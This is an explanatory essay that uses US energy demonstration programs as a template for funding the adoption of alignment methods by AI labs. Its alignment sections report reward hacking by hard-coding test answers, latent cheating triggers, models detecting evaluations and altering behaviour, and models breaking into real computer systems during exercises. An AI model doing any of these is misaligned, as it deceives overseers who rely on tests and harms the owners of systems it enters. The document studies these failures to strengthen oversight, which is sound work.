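# Energy demonstration programs as a model for funding alignment research

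## What a demonstration program is, and the problem it is meant to solve

An energy demonstration program is a government program that pays part of the cost of building the first full-scale examples of a new energy technology, such as a new kind of reactor or a power station that captures its carbon dioxide. A company normally pays the rest, and builds and operates the plant. The government hopes that other companies will later buy the technology without public help. The United States has run such programs since the 1950s. One helped start the commercial nuclear industry, and another spent more than a decade on a breeder reactor that was never finished.

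AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI models pursue the goals that people intend for them, and to check whether they do. Many of its results first appear in papers, tested on models smaller or older than the ones the public uses, and a handful of companies then decide which to adopt. Energy demonstration programs could be a template for funding the step from paper to adoption, because governments designed them for technologies that work in the laboratory but that no customer yet trusts.

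### From the laboratory to routine use

Energy analysts commonly divide a technology's life into research, a pilot plant, demonstration and adoption. *More and Better* (2020), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, uses the International Energy Agency's definition of demonstration, which is the operation of a prototype "at or near commercial scale" to gather technical, economic and environmental information. A pilot plant is smaller, and engineers use it to find out whether a process works at all outside the laboratory. Buyers also want to learn from a demonstration project what the technology costs and how reliably it works. The first full-scale plant is called the "first-of-a-kind" and is usually more expensive and riskier than later ones. Routine use begins when ordinary customers buy the technology repeatedly and without special funding.

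Demonstration programs build at full scale because small prototypes are poor guides to how large plants will perform. Scaling up brings out new faults, and the equipment has to fit into an existing grid, supply chain and body of regulation. One project may not be enough. *Closing the Energy-Demonstration Gap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes demonstration as a "phase" that ends when the risks are low enough for private investors to pay for the next few plants.

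The boiling water reactor passed through all of these stages. EPRI's *Interim Progress on Two White Papers Supporting Advanced Reactor Commercialization* (2016), a history from the electric utilities' research institute, traces who paid at each one. In this reactor, the cooling water boils inside the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine. In the early 1950s, engineers did not yet know whether a core would stay stable with water boiling in it. Argonne National Laboratory, working for the Atomic Energy Commission (the federal agency that then controlled nuclear research), built a small test reactor in Idaho called BORAX-I. Argonne started it in 1953 and deliberately destroyed it in a final test in July 1954. In 1956 Argonne started up a 5-megawatt plant, about the smallest size from which its designers thought they could extrapolate to a power station. These experiments also showed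 that the steam would not carry serious radioactive contamination into the turbine, which had been a practical worry.

The next reactors were built with a mix of private and public money. General Electric paid for its own 5-megawatt test reactor in California, then designed the 200-megawatt Dresden plant in Illinois for a group of utilities, which paid the estimated $117 million themselves. The group had applied to the Commission's new Power Reactor Demonstration Program but withdrew during contract negotiations, as Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues report in *Innovation Pathway Study* (2016). Two smaller plants took federal support. At Elk River in Minnesota, where the Commission owned the reactor, the estimated cost rose from $6.2 million to $11.4 million before construction began, and the 22-megawatt plant closed in 1968 after the five years it was contracted to run. At Big Rock Point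 in Michigan, the Commission supplied about 20 percent of the funds. The utility built that 70-megawatt plant on budget in 29 months and ran it until 1997.

In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered the Oyster Creek plant without government assistance because it expected the plant to compete with fossil fuel on cost. The 637-megawatt plant started up in 1969. Sowder (2020), in *Role of Government vs. Industry in Nuclear Power Commercialization*, puts the lead time for the American boiling water reactor at 13 years, counted from the decision to pursue a demonstration. General Electric sold Oyster Creek at a fixed "turnkey" price, so it was not quite an ordinary purchase. Gillespie and colleagues count 14 turnkey plants, on which General Electric and Westinghouse lost heavily. Routine use in the strict sense began when utilities ordered 44 more plants without a fixed price in about a year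 and a half.

Private investors have sometimes paid for a first-of-a-kind plant, as they did with Dresden, which was forty times the size of the test reactors before it. But they could build on federal experiments, and a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, limited what the industry would owe after an accident. General Electric had told Congress that work on Dresden would stop without the law.

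The order of testing and construction also mattered. In 1959 and 1960, construction began on two plants, in South Dakota and Puerto Rico, that would heat their steam a second time inside the reactor. Argonne did not begin testing that idea until 1962. Both plants ran into severe technical trouble and closed in 1968. Because they were built at the same time, neither team could learn from the other's mistakes. Allen (1976), in *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development*, found that, more generally, the Commission did not distinguish experimental projects from demonstrations.

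### Why private money is scarce at this stage

Private money is scarce between research and commercial use, a stretch analysts call the "valley of death". *Across the "Second Valley of Death"* (Hart, 2017) describes two such valleys, one between research and a prototype and a second at demonstration. *Public support for low-carbon demonstrations* (Nemet, 2023) gives four reasons why private incentives are weak at the demonstration stage: spillovers to other firms, large capital needs, technical risk and uncertain demand.

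Spillovers arise because the company that builds first pays to discover the faults, while its rivals can hire its engineers or copy whatever worked. In many industries an early lead would make up for this. ITIF points out that the lead is worth less in energy, because the product is usually plain electricity or fuel and has to compete with the output of older plants that have had decades to get cheaper.

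Demonstration projects also cost a lot. ITIF cites a review by Nemet and his colleagues in which the median project cost $64 million and the most expensive cost billions. Venture capital funds accept technical risk, but not on billion-dollar projects. The investors who finance ordinary power stations handle sums of that size, but they will not accept the risk that a new technology fails when scaled up.

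Demand is uncertain because a plant takes years to build and energy prices change in the meantime. Falling oil prices undercut the synthetic fuel projects of the 1980s. Demand for carbon capture is even less certain, because a captured tonne of carbon dioxide has little value unless a government puts a price on emissions, and governments change their policies.

These reasons do not all justify public money to the same degree, as a simple calculation shows. Let *C* be the cost of a plant, *p* the chance that it works, *B* the benefit to everyone if it does, and *s* the share of that benefit that the company building it can keep. Assuming nobody is averse to risk, the company builds if *p* × *s* × *B* is greater than *C*, and the public gains if *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. Suppose a plant costs $100 million, has an even chance of working, and would be worth $500 million to everyone together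 if it worked. A company that keeps 30 percent of the benefit expects $75 million and does not build, although the expected benefit to everyone is $250 million. A public contribution of a little over $25 million would make the plant worth building for the company.

If the chance of success is only one in ten, the expected benefit falls to $50 million and nobody should build the plant, with or without a subsidy. Technical risk alone is therefore a weak argument for public money. If the chance of success stays at its original value but the builder could keep half the benefit, it would expect $125 million and build anyway, so the subsidy would change nothing. Such a subsidy lacks what economists call additionality, the extent to which public money causes work that would not otherwise have happened. The case for a demonstration program depends mostly on *s*, the share of the benefit that the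 builder can keep, and it is stronger where the sums are too large for any one company to risk. In practice, officials know none of these numbers in advance, and the company applying for the money has a strong incentive to understate *s*.

### The case against letting governments do it

The opposing worry is that governments choose such projects badly and then cannot stop them. The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll named the problem in their 1991 book *The Technology Pork Barrel*, and the phrase now refers to projects that political interests keep alive after the technical or economic case has failed. A large plant brings jobs to a congressional district, which wins it defenders in Congress. Sponsors have a reason to quote a low price at the start and raise it later, once the project has those defenders. *Issues in Science and Technology* also describes problems within the Department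 of Energy, including annual budgets for projects that last many years and a culture that puts scientific achievement ahead of commercial viability.

*The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support* (Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus, 2018) treats the two arguments as a dilemma between market failure and government failure. Both arguments can be true of the same project, in which case the useful question is whether better design makes government failure less common.

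There is some evidence that sharing costs with industry can improve the return on these programs. The National Research Council reviewed 22 years of the Energy Department's fossil fuel research, including demonstrations. Programs from 1978 to 1986, when the department was paying for very large synthetic fuel plants, cost $6.0 billion and brought economic benefits of about $3.4 billion. Those begun between 1986 and 2000, as the department moved towards sharing costs with industry, cost $4.5 billion and brought $7.4 billion. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the department's goals changed over the same years and in most cases the reviewers found no reliable way to separate its contribution from that of the companies.

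A demonstration program can succeed even if one of its plants fails. One purpose of a demonstration is to find out that something does not work before many people buy it. If every project succeeded, the program would probably be choosing projects that companies would have funded themselves.

### The parts of a program, and seven examples

Three terms describe most of what a government can adjust. The first is the cost share, the fraction of a project's cost that each party pays, in cash or in kind (such as staff time or the use of a laboratory). In the opening round of the Power Reactor Demonstration Program, for example, the Commission fixed its contribution in advance and the company paid for any overrun (Davis 2014, *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace III*). Much of the federal help came in kind, as research in government laboratories and the free loan of nuclear fuel for up to seven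 years.

A decision point, or go/no-go decision, is a time set in advance when a project must pass a test to receive its next round of funding. Demand pull is a price, a rule or a customer need that makes adopters want the technology once it works. The National Research Council gives energy efficiency standards for buildings as a strong example.

The seven American programs below differ on all of these. One, Clinch River in Tennessee, was to be a breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, examined an early plan that put the Atomic Energy Commission's contribution at about $422 million. Another, the Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program, began with the fiscal 2020 budget, and Congress wrote it into law in the Energy Act of 2020, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The U.S. Nuclear R&D Imperative*.

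| Program | Years | Public money | What was built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Reactor Demonstration Program | 1955 to late 1960s | Part of $12.7 billion (2010 dollars) for all civilian reactor research, 1954–72 (Gillespie and colleagues) | Twelve demonstration reactors of the program's era, Dresden among them, plus two larger plants (Sowder) |
| Clinch River breeder reactor | 1970–83 | About $422 million in an early plan (GAO); spending later passed $1 billion | No reactor; Congress ended the funding |
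| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | 1980–86 | Up to about $20 billion available at first, mostly unspent | A handful of plants, including coal gasification in California and Louisiana |
| Clean Coal Technology program | 1986 to 2000s | More than $1 billion | About thirty projects, many of them pollution controls for power stations |
| Carbon capture projects | 2009 onward | About $1 billion, including some $130 million on FutureGen, a plant never finished (ITIF) | Capture at a Texas coal plant (Petra Nova) and an Illinois ethanol plant (Decatur), among others |
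| Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations | 2021 onward | About $25 billion available | No major plant by 2025, when the Energy Department cancelled many awards |
| Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program | 2020 onward | Up to about $3 billion for two reactors | Reactors planned in Wyoming and Texas, neither finished |

The sums are not directly comparable, because those for the Synthetic Fuels Corporation and the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations are what Congress made available, which was far more than either paid out.

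### The same question for alignment

An alignment method is a technique for making an AI model pursue intended goals, or for checking whether it does. Examples include training a model on people's ratings of its answers and examining its internal workings for signs of deception. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The alignment cost is the money, computing power, time or model performance that a lab gives up by using an alignment method.

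Nemet's four reasons apply to alignment research to different degrees. Spillovers look at least as strong as in energy, because rivals can copy a published method at little expense and much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people who never paid for it. Technical risk also applies, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The need for capital is a weaker argument because frontier labs already raise and spend billions, although outside researchers cannot. Demand is the least certain of the four. A utility that buys a reactor can sell the electricity, but it is not obvious what a lab could sell as a result of adopting a better check for deception.

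Energy and alignment demonstrations also differ in kind. More than a decade passed between the decision to demonstrate a reactor and a commercial plant based on it. AI labs replace their models within months, so a demonstration could be out of date before anyone publishes the results. However, a lab can stop using a method after adopting it, which isn't possible with a half-built power station.

No established program applies the energy model to alignment, so the two have to be compared part by part. The first question is whether alignment methods stall between publication and use in production models for reasons like those that stall energy technologies. If they do, the second is whether cost sharing, staged funding, published results and a source of later demand would get them into production.

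## How alignment methods reach production models today

A frontier lab that invents an alignment method usually goes on to use it in its products. OpenAI was using deliberative alignment before it published the idea, and Anthropic was training a commercial model with inoculation prompting within four months of the first papers. There is much less evidence of labs adopting methods from outside, and few methods have clearly spread from one lab to another. An alignment demonstration program would therefore have a narrower gap to fill than the energy programs had.

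An alignment method that went through every stage would start as a published result. Other researchers would reproduce it on a small model or an open one, which anyone can download. A lab would then try it on one of its own models, build it into training or pre-release checks, and keep using it for later models. Finally, a second lab would adopt it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, has gone all the way from research to production. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced its modern form in 2017, on video games and simulated robots, and OpenAI applied it to a commercial language model in early 2022. The major labs now all use RLHF or a variant in which an AI model supplies the ratings, as AE Studio, a consultancy that promotes alignment research, points out in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering"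 of AI*. More recent methods have moved from research toward production faster than RLHF did, but they have not yet got as far.

### Deliberative alignment at OpenAI

Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of its safety rules, whereas older safety training left the model to infer the rules from examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the procedure. Engineers start with a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and train it only to be helpful. They then show it the relevant safety rules alongside difficult requests and collect its reasoning and answers. They delete the rules from these records and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), in which a second model that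 can see the rules helps score the answers.

OpenAI published this description on December 20, 2024, after it had used the method on its "o-series" of reasoning models. The *o1 system card* (2024), which reports OpenAI's safety tests of the first of these models, is dated December 5. Any trials on smaller models took place inside the company, and outsiders learned of the method only after it was in a product.

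OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o and with models from Anthropic and Google. o1 resisted more jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, and refused fewer harmless requests. When labs reduce one of these errors, they usually increase the other. But the comparison does not isolate the method's effect, because o1 reasons before it answers and the older models did not.

The cost of alignment appears to have been modest, because the procedure needs no human-written answers and OpenAI was already paying for the computing that lets o1 reason at length. A second lab would need detailed written rules to train on. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) listed no detailed public specification for Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama, xAI's Grok or three leading Chinese models. This is only weak evidence that their developers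 haven't adopted the procedure, since they could train on private rules.

### Inoculation prompting at Anthropic

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the visible tests and fails on everything else. Inoculation prompting is a remedy for training examples that contain cheating. Trainers add an instruction that asks for the cheating, so the model tends to learn to cheat on request rather than in general. That instruction is absent when the public uses the model.

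Two teams published the idea on the same day in October 2025, according to *Inoculation prompting*, a post announcing both papers. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Inoculation Prompting*, included researchers from Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues wrote the other paper, which has the same main title and appears on the website of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

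The first experiments were small. Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B, an open model, on programming answers that all cheated by hard-coding the expected result. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. But in a test on flattery with an even smaller model, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in one prompt removed much of the benefit. Both teams tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed examples. Tan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the method would carry over to reinforcement learning, where a model can discover new ways of cheating.

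Anthropic researchers tried inoculation prompting there the following month. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 11, 2026 listed it among the measures used to train Claude Opus 4.6 "in our highest-risk settings". Training finished before the report appeared, so the delay before production use was at most four months. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also used the method as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April. No other lab is known to use it.

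It is hard to say how much the method helped Claude. Anthropic reports that reward hacking was not significantly more common in Opus 4.6 than in earlier models, despite far more reinforcement learning, except for a moderate rise in over-eager behaviour when the model operated a computer's graphical interface. But Anthropic had introduced several measures against reward hacking together, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of any one of them.

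Africa and Holmes provide cleaner figures from an open model with 27 billion parameters. After training on cheating code, the model hard-coded its answers to new problems 96 percent of the time. A version of inoculation that mixes in honest examples cut this to 5 percent. When the researchers typed the inoculation prompt or a close variant, as any user could, the rate rose to 76 percent. The original model cheated 32 percent of the time when given the same prompt.

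Tan and colleagues had warned that such a trigger might remain, but the detailed studies came after Anthropic had adopted the method. *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) showed that several common remedies can leave bad behaviour that appears only with particular prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) studied a related method applied earlier in training and found that even a prompt negating the original instruction often brought the behaviour back. The reactors in South Dakota and Puerto Rico also preceded the tests, but Anthropic can simply leave a prompt out of its next training run.

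### Activation probes in Gemini

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. The model produces these numbers anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of the service, while having a second, equally capable model read every conversation could double it. Google uses probes to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. This is more a misuse problem than an alignment problem, but researchers also study probes as a way to detect deception by the model itself.

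Simple probes date from 2016. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) explains why the published designs were not ready for a commercial service. Probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones, and training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much.

A basic probe shows one way this can happen. It scores each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each and every harmless token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is +4.5 and the probe flags the prompt. If the same request sits inside a document of 10,000 tokens, the average falls to about −0.9 and the request gets through. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe with several learned detectors that adds up each detector's highest token score. Adding harmless text cannot lower that total, although a harmless token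 that happens to score high can still raise it.

The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the least certain 8 percent of cases to Flash brought the error rate below that of either system alone, though the margins of error were wide. The new probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence.

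The findings informed the probes that Google had deployed in its public Gemini models by the time the paper came out in January 2026. Of the methods here, this one most resembles an energy demonstration, because conditions of real use exposed a fault that small tests had missed and the engineers published the fix. It is also the best recent example of ideas moving between labs. Kramár and colleagues compared their designs with one for long prompts that Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic had published in 2025, and both groups studied passing uncertain cases to a larger model.

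### Interpretability in release audits

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal activity represents. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, separates that activity into features that people can often name. Anthropic and outside researchers published influential results with it in autumn 2023. More than two years later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic still described its use of such tools in the alignment assessment as an experiment.

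The practice became regular during 2026. Anthropic now has an AI investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of its automated tests, and a second model scores the findings. One score covers whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results for four models: 32 percent of transcripts for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. It also criticises Anthropic for leaving unclear how far this awareness changed the models' behaviour.

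Checking a model before use can delay the lab very little. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent, while a team ran about a dozen checks in parallel, according to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary of the system card. The cost of salaries and computing for those checks is not public.

The benefit is harder to establish, because audits find faults but do not repair them, and these audits missed some serious ones. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic said its release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment that severe. It had never tested the models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Interpretability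 later gave weak evidence that Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, was less sure of this internally.

### Where methods get stuck

In all of these cases, the lab that adopted the method had its own staff working on it. No frontier lab has publicly reported using gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2024, in a production model. During training, gradient routing directs whatever the model learns from flagged examples into a separate set of parameters, which engineers delete before release. In principle this removes a bad trait, whereas inoculation can leave the trait in the model, where some prompts can still bring it out.

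A likely reason is lost performance. Africa and Holmes tested a recent version of gradient routing on three open models. On the same programming task, models trained with inoculation wrote correct code 60 to 67 percent of the time. With gradient routing, one model did so 50 percent of the time and another 32 percent, while the third wrote almost no correct code because its training had broken down. Their own improvement on inoculation, which ties the bad behaviour to a token that users cannot type, also made one of the three models lose some of the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. These are early results, and a well-funded team might reduce the losses, but until that happens product managers have no reason to accept them.

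Lack of access is a second obstacle. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that research requiring frontier models and a lot of computing power is often difficult for outsiders. The fund it announced typically gives projects between £50,000 and £1 million. An outside team can show that a method works on an open model with 30 billion parameters, but it usually cannot find out whether the method still works after a lab's full training process.

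In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten alignment failures. According to Anthropic's summary, the best method against deception outperformed the ideas of experienced safety researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. If AI agents can produce promising methods, a shortage of ideas is probably not the main constraint. The team did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which any commercial model would go through. A demonstration project could pay for that test.

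The tests are a third obstacle, because models increasingly recognise them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model took it in 34 percent of runs. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a behaviour benchmark cut the rate to 7 percent. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but a method that reduces cheating in tests may only have made the model better at spotting them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research has no clear standard of success, so even honest AI researchers could produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong.

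Real failures can supply better tests. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal use of a new model after the model took unwanted actions, then building evaluations from those incidents. Improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. Outsiders rarely have records of such incidents.

The evidence for the fourth obstacle, that nobody inside a lab may be responsible for trying outside methods, is only indirect. One participant in *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, an online discussion from 2026, estimated that only a few hundred people across the field do direct alignment work. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests that the US government subsidise computing for labs' alignment teams, which would make most sense if those teams are short of it. Someone who has to reproduce an outside paper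 on a production model must find the time and the computing, and may get little credit if the attempt fails.

### Which methods labs would pay for themselves

Labs have a commercial reason to adopt some of these methods. For those methods, the builder's share of the benefit, *s*, is high, and a subsidy would lead to little adoption beyond what would happen anyway. The last column of this table is a judgement based on the cases above.

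| Method | What the lab gains | What the lab gives up | Case for public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | A more useful product | Pay for human raters | None |
| Deliberative alignment | Fewer jailbreaks and fewer needless refusals | Extra training | Weak |
| Activation probes | Screening at a tiny fraction of the usual cost | Engineers' time | Weak |
| Inoculation prompting | Less cheating on customers' tasks | Little, but a hidden trigger can remain | Weak for adoption, stronger for studying side effects |
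| Interpretability in audits | Some early warning | Specialist staff and some delay | Moderate |
| Gradient routing | Little at present | Much of the model's coding ability in two of three trials | Strong for a trial at full scale |

The division can change. After a model breaks into another company's systems, the lab has its own reasons to want audits that previously looked like a public service. OpenAI's pause is an example of a lab bearing some of the consequences of a model's bad behaviour. The public share is largest for failures that are rare and very harmful, because customers seldom see them and the lab could not pay for all the damage.

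*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 1,178 papers, concluded that business incentives increasingly set companies' research priorities. Only 4 percent of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation, but the figure for academic papers was just 6 percent, so the profit motive cannot fully explain the low share.

### How far to trust the labs' own accounts

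Nearly everything known about production use comes from very few of the companies themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind held the top three places in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and Anthropic's lead rests partly on its greater openness. These histories may not be typical of Meta, xAI or the Chinese labs. The measurements are also hard to combine. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) notes that labs often test different things, or run the same test with different settings.

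Outside checks give some reassurance. Anthropic removes passages from its public risk reports for security and commercial reasons, but the evaluation group METR read the unredacted Opus 4.6 report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. The labs also correct themselves. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Anthropic first described its cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures, and later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

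A lab can truthfully say that it uses a safeguard even when the safeguard has large gaps in coverage. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters did not run on a stream of contractors' conversations until April 2026. The dates for the methods traced here are therefore more reliable than any impression of how widely a lab applies them, and the measured effects deserve the most caution.

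The sample is also biased towards successful methods. Labs have much more reason to write about methods that worked than about ones they tried and dropped, so the short delays at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are for methods that succeeded. Nobody outside the labs can say what fraction of promising methods failed an internal trial, or how many never had one.

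## Sharing the cost between government and company

The US government usually pays no more than half the cost of an energy demonstration. A company with its own money in a plant has a reason to control costs and to give up if the technology looks hopeless. The limit also lets the government support more plants. The rule suits alignment research less well, because a lab gains little from the methods that most need public money, so an offer to pay half may not persuade it to try them.

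### The Clean Coal rules

The Energy Department worked out its cost-sharing rules for the Clean Coal Technology program over five rounds of applications. Congress started the program with $750 million left over from the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, and wanted companies to propose and run the projects. *Clean Coal Technology Program*, by department officials Godley and Joseph, reports that by 1994 the department had committed $2.7 billion to 45 projects with a total cost of nearly $7 billion. Not all of them went ahead. Godley and Joseph put the private contribution at "roughly two dollars" for each federal dollar, but their totals give about $1.60.

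The department could pay at most 50 percent of a project's estimated cost, and it often paid less. Its share was 50 percent for Tampa Electric's $261 million plant in Florida, which was to turn coal into gas before burning it. Its share was 20 percent for a $918 million power station that Appalachian Power planned in West Virginia.

Congress also applied the limit to each phase of a project, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned in DOE's Clean Coal Technology Program* (1994). Suppose a $200 million plant costs $20 million to design, $140 million to build and $40 million to test. With only an overall limit, the department could pay the first $100 million by itself, and the company could quit during construction without having spent anything. Under the phase rule, the company would have spent $10 million of its own money by the end of the design phase.

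If a project went over budget, the department could add up to 25 percent of its original contribution, or $25 million on the same $200 million plant with costs split equally. If that plant's cost rose by $100 million, the company would have to pay at least $75 million of the increase, and the federal share of the total would fall from 50 percent to about 42 percent or less. The department gave no extra money to a company that had won its award partly by promising to cover any shortfall. These terms were more generous than those in the opening round of the Power Reactor Demonstration Program, where the company paid for the whole overrun.

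The rule on outside money was more disputed. A sponsor, meaning the company in charge of a project, could count contributions from other non-federal participants towards its own half. In a $100 million project, the department might pay $50 million, other participants $40 million and the sponsor only $10 million. GAO found that the practice had greatly reduced the sponsor's own investment in a few projects, and argued that sponsors would manage better with more of their own money at risk. It also pointed out that the department could share the benefit of outside money. If the $40 million were subtracted from the total first, the department and the sponsor would pay $30 million each. The department replied that small companies could not afford to sponsor projects on stricter terms.

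Both arguments apply to AI. A nonprofit with a promising method could not pay half the cost of testing it on a production model, so it would need other backers. A frontier lab could easily pay half, so there is little reason to let it count a philanthropist's grant toward its share.

Requiring companies to pay half also filtered the projects. By December 1993 sponsors had withdrawn 15, many because they could not arrange the financing. Ten withdrew before signing an agreement and cost the department nothing. The department had spent about $21 million on the other five, roughly 3 percent of its spending on all projects up to early 1994. Such a filter favors what investors want to buy, which is useful when the goal is a commercial power plant but would be less useful for choosing safety methods with mostly public benefits.

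### Why the department loosened repayment

The department originally expected successful companies to pay the money back. In the first round, it asked for a share of any net revenue from the demonstration plant and of later sales and licences. Sponsors objected that this would make it harder for them to compete, and the argument held up negotiations for a long time. Godley and Joseph add that a government claim on the plant's revenue made the project less attractive to investors, which made it harder for companies to raise their half of the money.

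Over the next two rounds, the department gave up its claim on the plants' revenue and dropped an adjustment for inflation. From the third round on, a company owed 0.5 percent of its revenue from selling or leasing equipment that used the technology, and 5 percent of its licence fees. Only business in the United States counted. Negotiators could allow a grace period of up to five years, and the department could waive repayment altogether if repaying would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. After 20 years, the department would forgive any remaining balance.

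At these rates, a company would have to sell $10 billion of equipment in the United States to repay a $50 million contribution from sales alone. Several sponsors told GAO that the terms had become so lenient that the department would not recover much. By March 1994 companies had made only two commercial sales of technology from the program, and no company yet owed any repayment. It was too early to judge the final result, but the department had plainly decided that adoption mattered more than repayment. Godley and Joseph wrote that the return would be a cleaner environment, not necessarily a financial one.

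Repayment would make even less sense for alignment. Labs do not usually sell alignment methods, so there would be no separate revenue to take a percentage of. A government that wants something in return could more sensibly ask the lab to publish the results.

### When the cost of a project rises

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires companies or other non-federal sources to pay at least 20 percent of the cost of research and development projects and at least 50 percent of the cost of demonstrations (OpenJurist, *Cost sharing*). A 1992 energy act had already set both percentages and let the Department of Energy waive the 20 percent minimum for basic research (GovInfo, *Cost sharing*). Energy officials told GAO that the federal share should fall as a technology approaches the market, because companies then have more to gain from it.

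A percentage limit on the government's share does not cap the dollars it spends. *US cost-sharing thrusts next-gen nuclear into construction phase* (Shenk, 2026) reports that the Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program pays up to half the cost of its projects. In 2021 the Department of Energy committed $1.2 billion to X-energy, which plans four small reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas. In August 2026 X-energy's chief executive, Clay Sell, told investors that the company would receive another $1 billion under the same cost-sharing terms (*X-energy, TerraPower share updates on advanced reactor projects*, Nuclear News, 2026). BIC Magazine reported the amount as "up to" $1 billion, and both publications put the new total at about $2.15 billion.

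If X-energy matches every federal dollar, the shared cost has risen from about $2.4 billion to about $4.3 billion. The company would still pay half, so the department has kept to the limit on its share, but its commitment has grown by nearly 80 percent. The Clean Coal rule on overruns would have allowed an increase of about $300 million. X-energy did not yet have a construction permit and expected a decision on one in the first half of 2027. The department has also promised $2 billion to TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, so it could now spend more than $4 billion on the two projects.

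The government has good reasons to pay more when costs rise, because buyers learn very little from a half-finished demonstration and first estimates for new technologies are often wrong. But if the company knows the government will pay half of whatever the project ends up costing, the company loses only 50 cents for each dollar it wastes.

The department used a different arrangement for a third company, Kairos Power, which can receive up to $303 million in fixed payments as it completes agreed stages of work. If a stage costs more than planned, Kairos pays the difference. The company told Shenk that the award had produced a lot of technical progress for a modest public investment, though a recipient would be expected to say so. Fixed payments suit companies that can raise money elsewhere, as Kairos has.

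For alignment trials, a dollar cap on the government's contribution would matter more than the percentage it pays. Labs keep building larger models, and the cost of repeating a training run grows with them. If a government promised to pay half the computing bill for a trial on "the lab's current model", that bill could multiply before the trial began.

### How large a share is enough

Let *c* be the cost to a lab of adopting an alignment method, *b* the benefit that the lab itself can expect, and *g* the share of the cost that the government pays. The lab's own part of the cost is (1 − *g*) × *c*, so it adopts the method if

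*b* ≥ (1 − *g*) × *c*.

The smallest share that will persuade it is therefore

*g* = 1 − *b*/*c*.

If a method costs $10 million and would bring the lab $6 million, the government has to pay 40 percent, or $4 million. If the method would bring the lab more than it costs, the lab will adopt it anyway and any subsidy is wasted.

The next table shows what happens if the government offers the usual 50 percent for a $10 million method.

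| Benefit to the lab | Smallest sufficient share | Result of a 50 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 80 percent | The lab declines |
| $4 million | 60 percent | The lab declines |
| $6 million | 40 percent | The lab adopts; the government pays $1 million more than it had to |
| $9 million | 10 percent | The lab adopts; the government pays $4 million more than it had to |
| $12 million | None | The lab would have adopted anyway; the government wastes $5 million |

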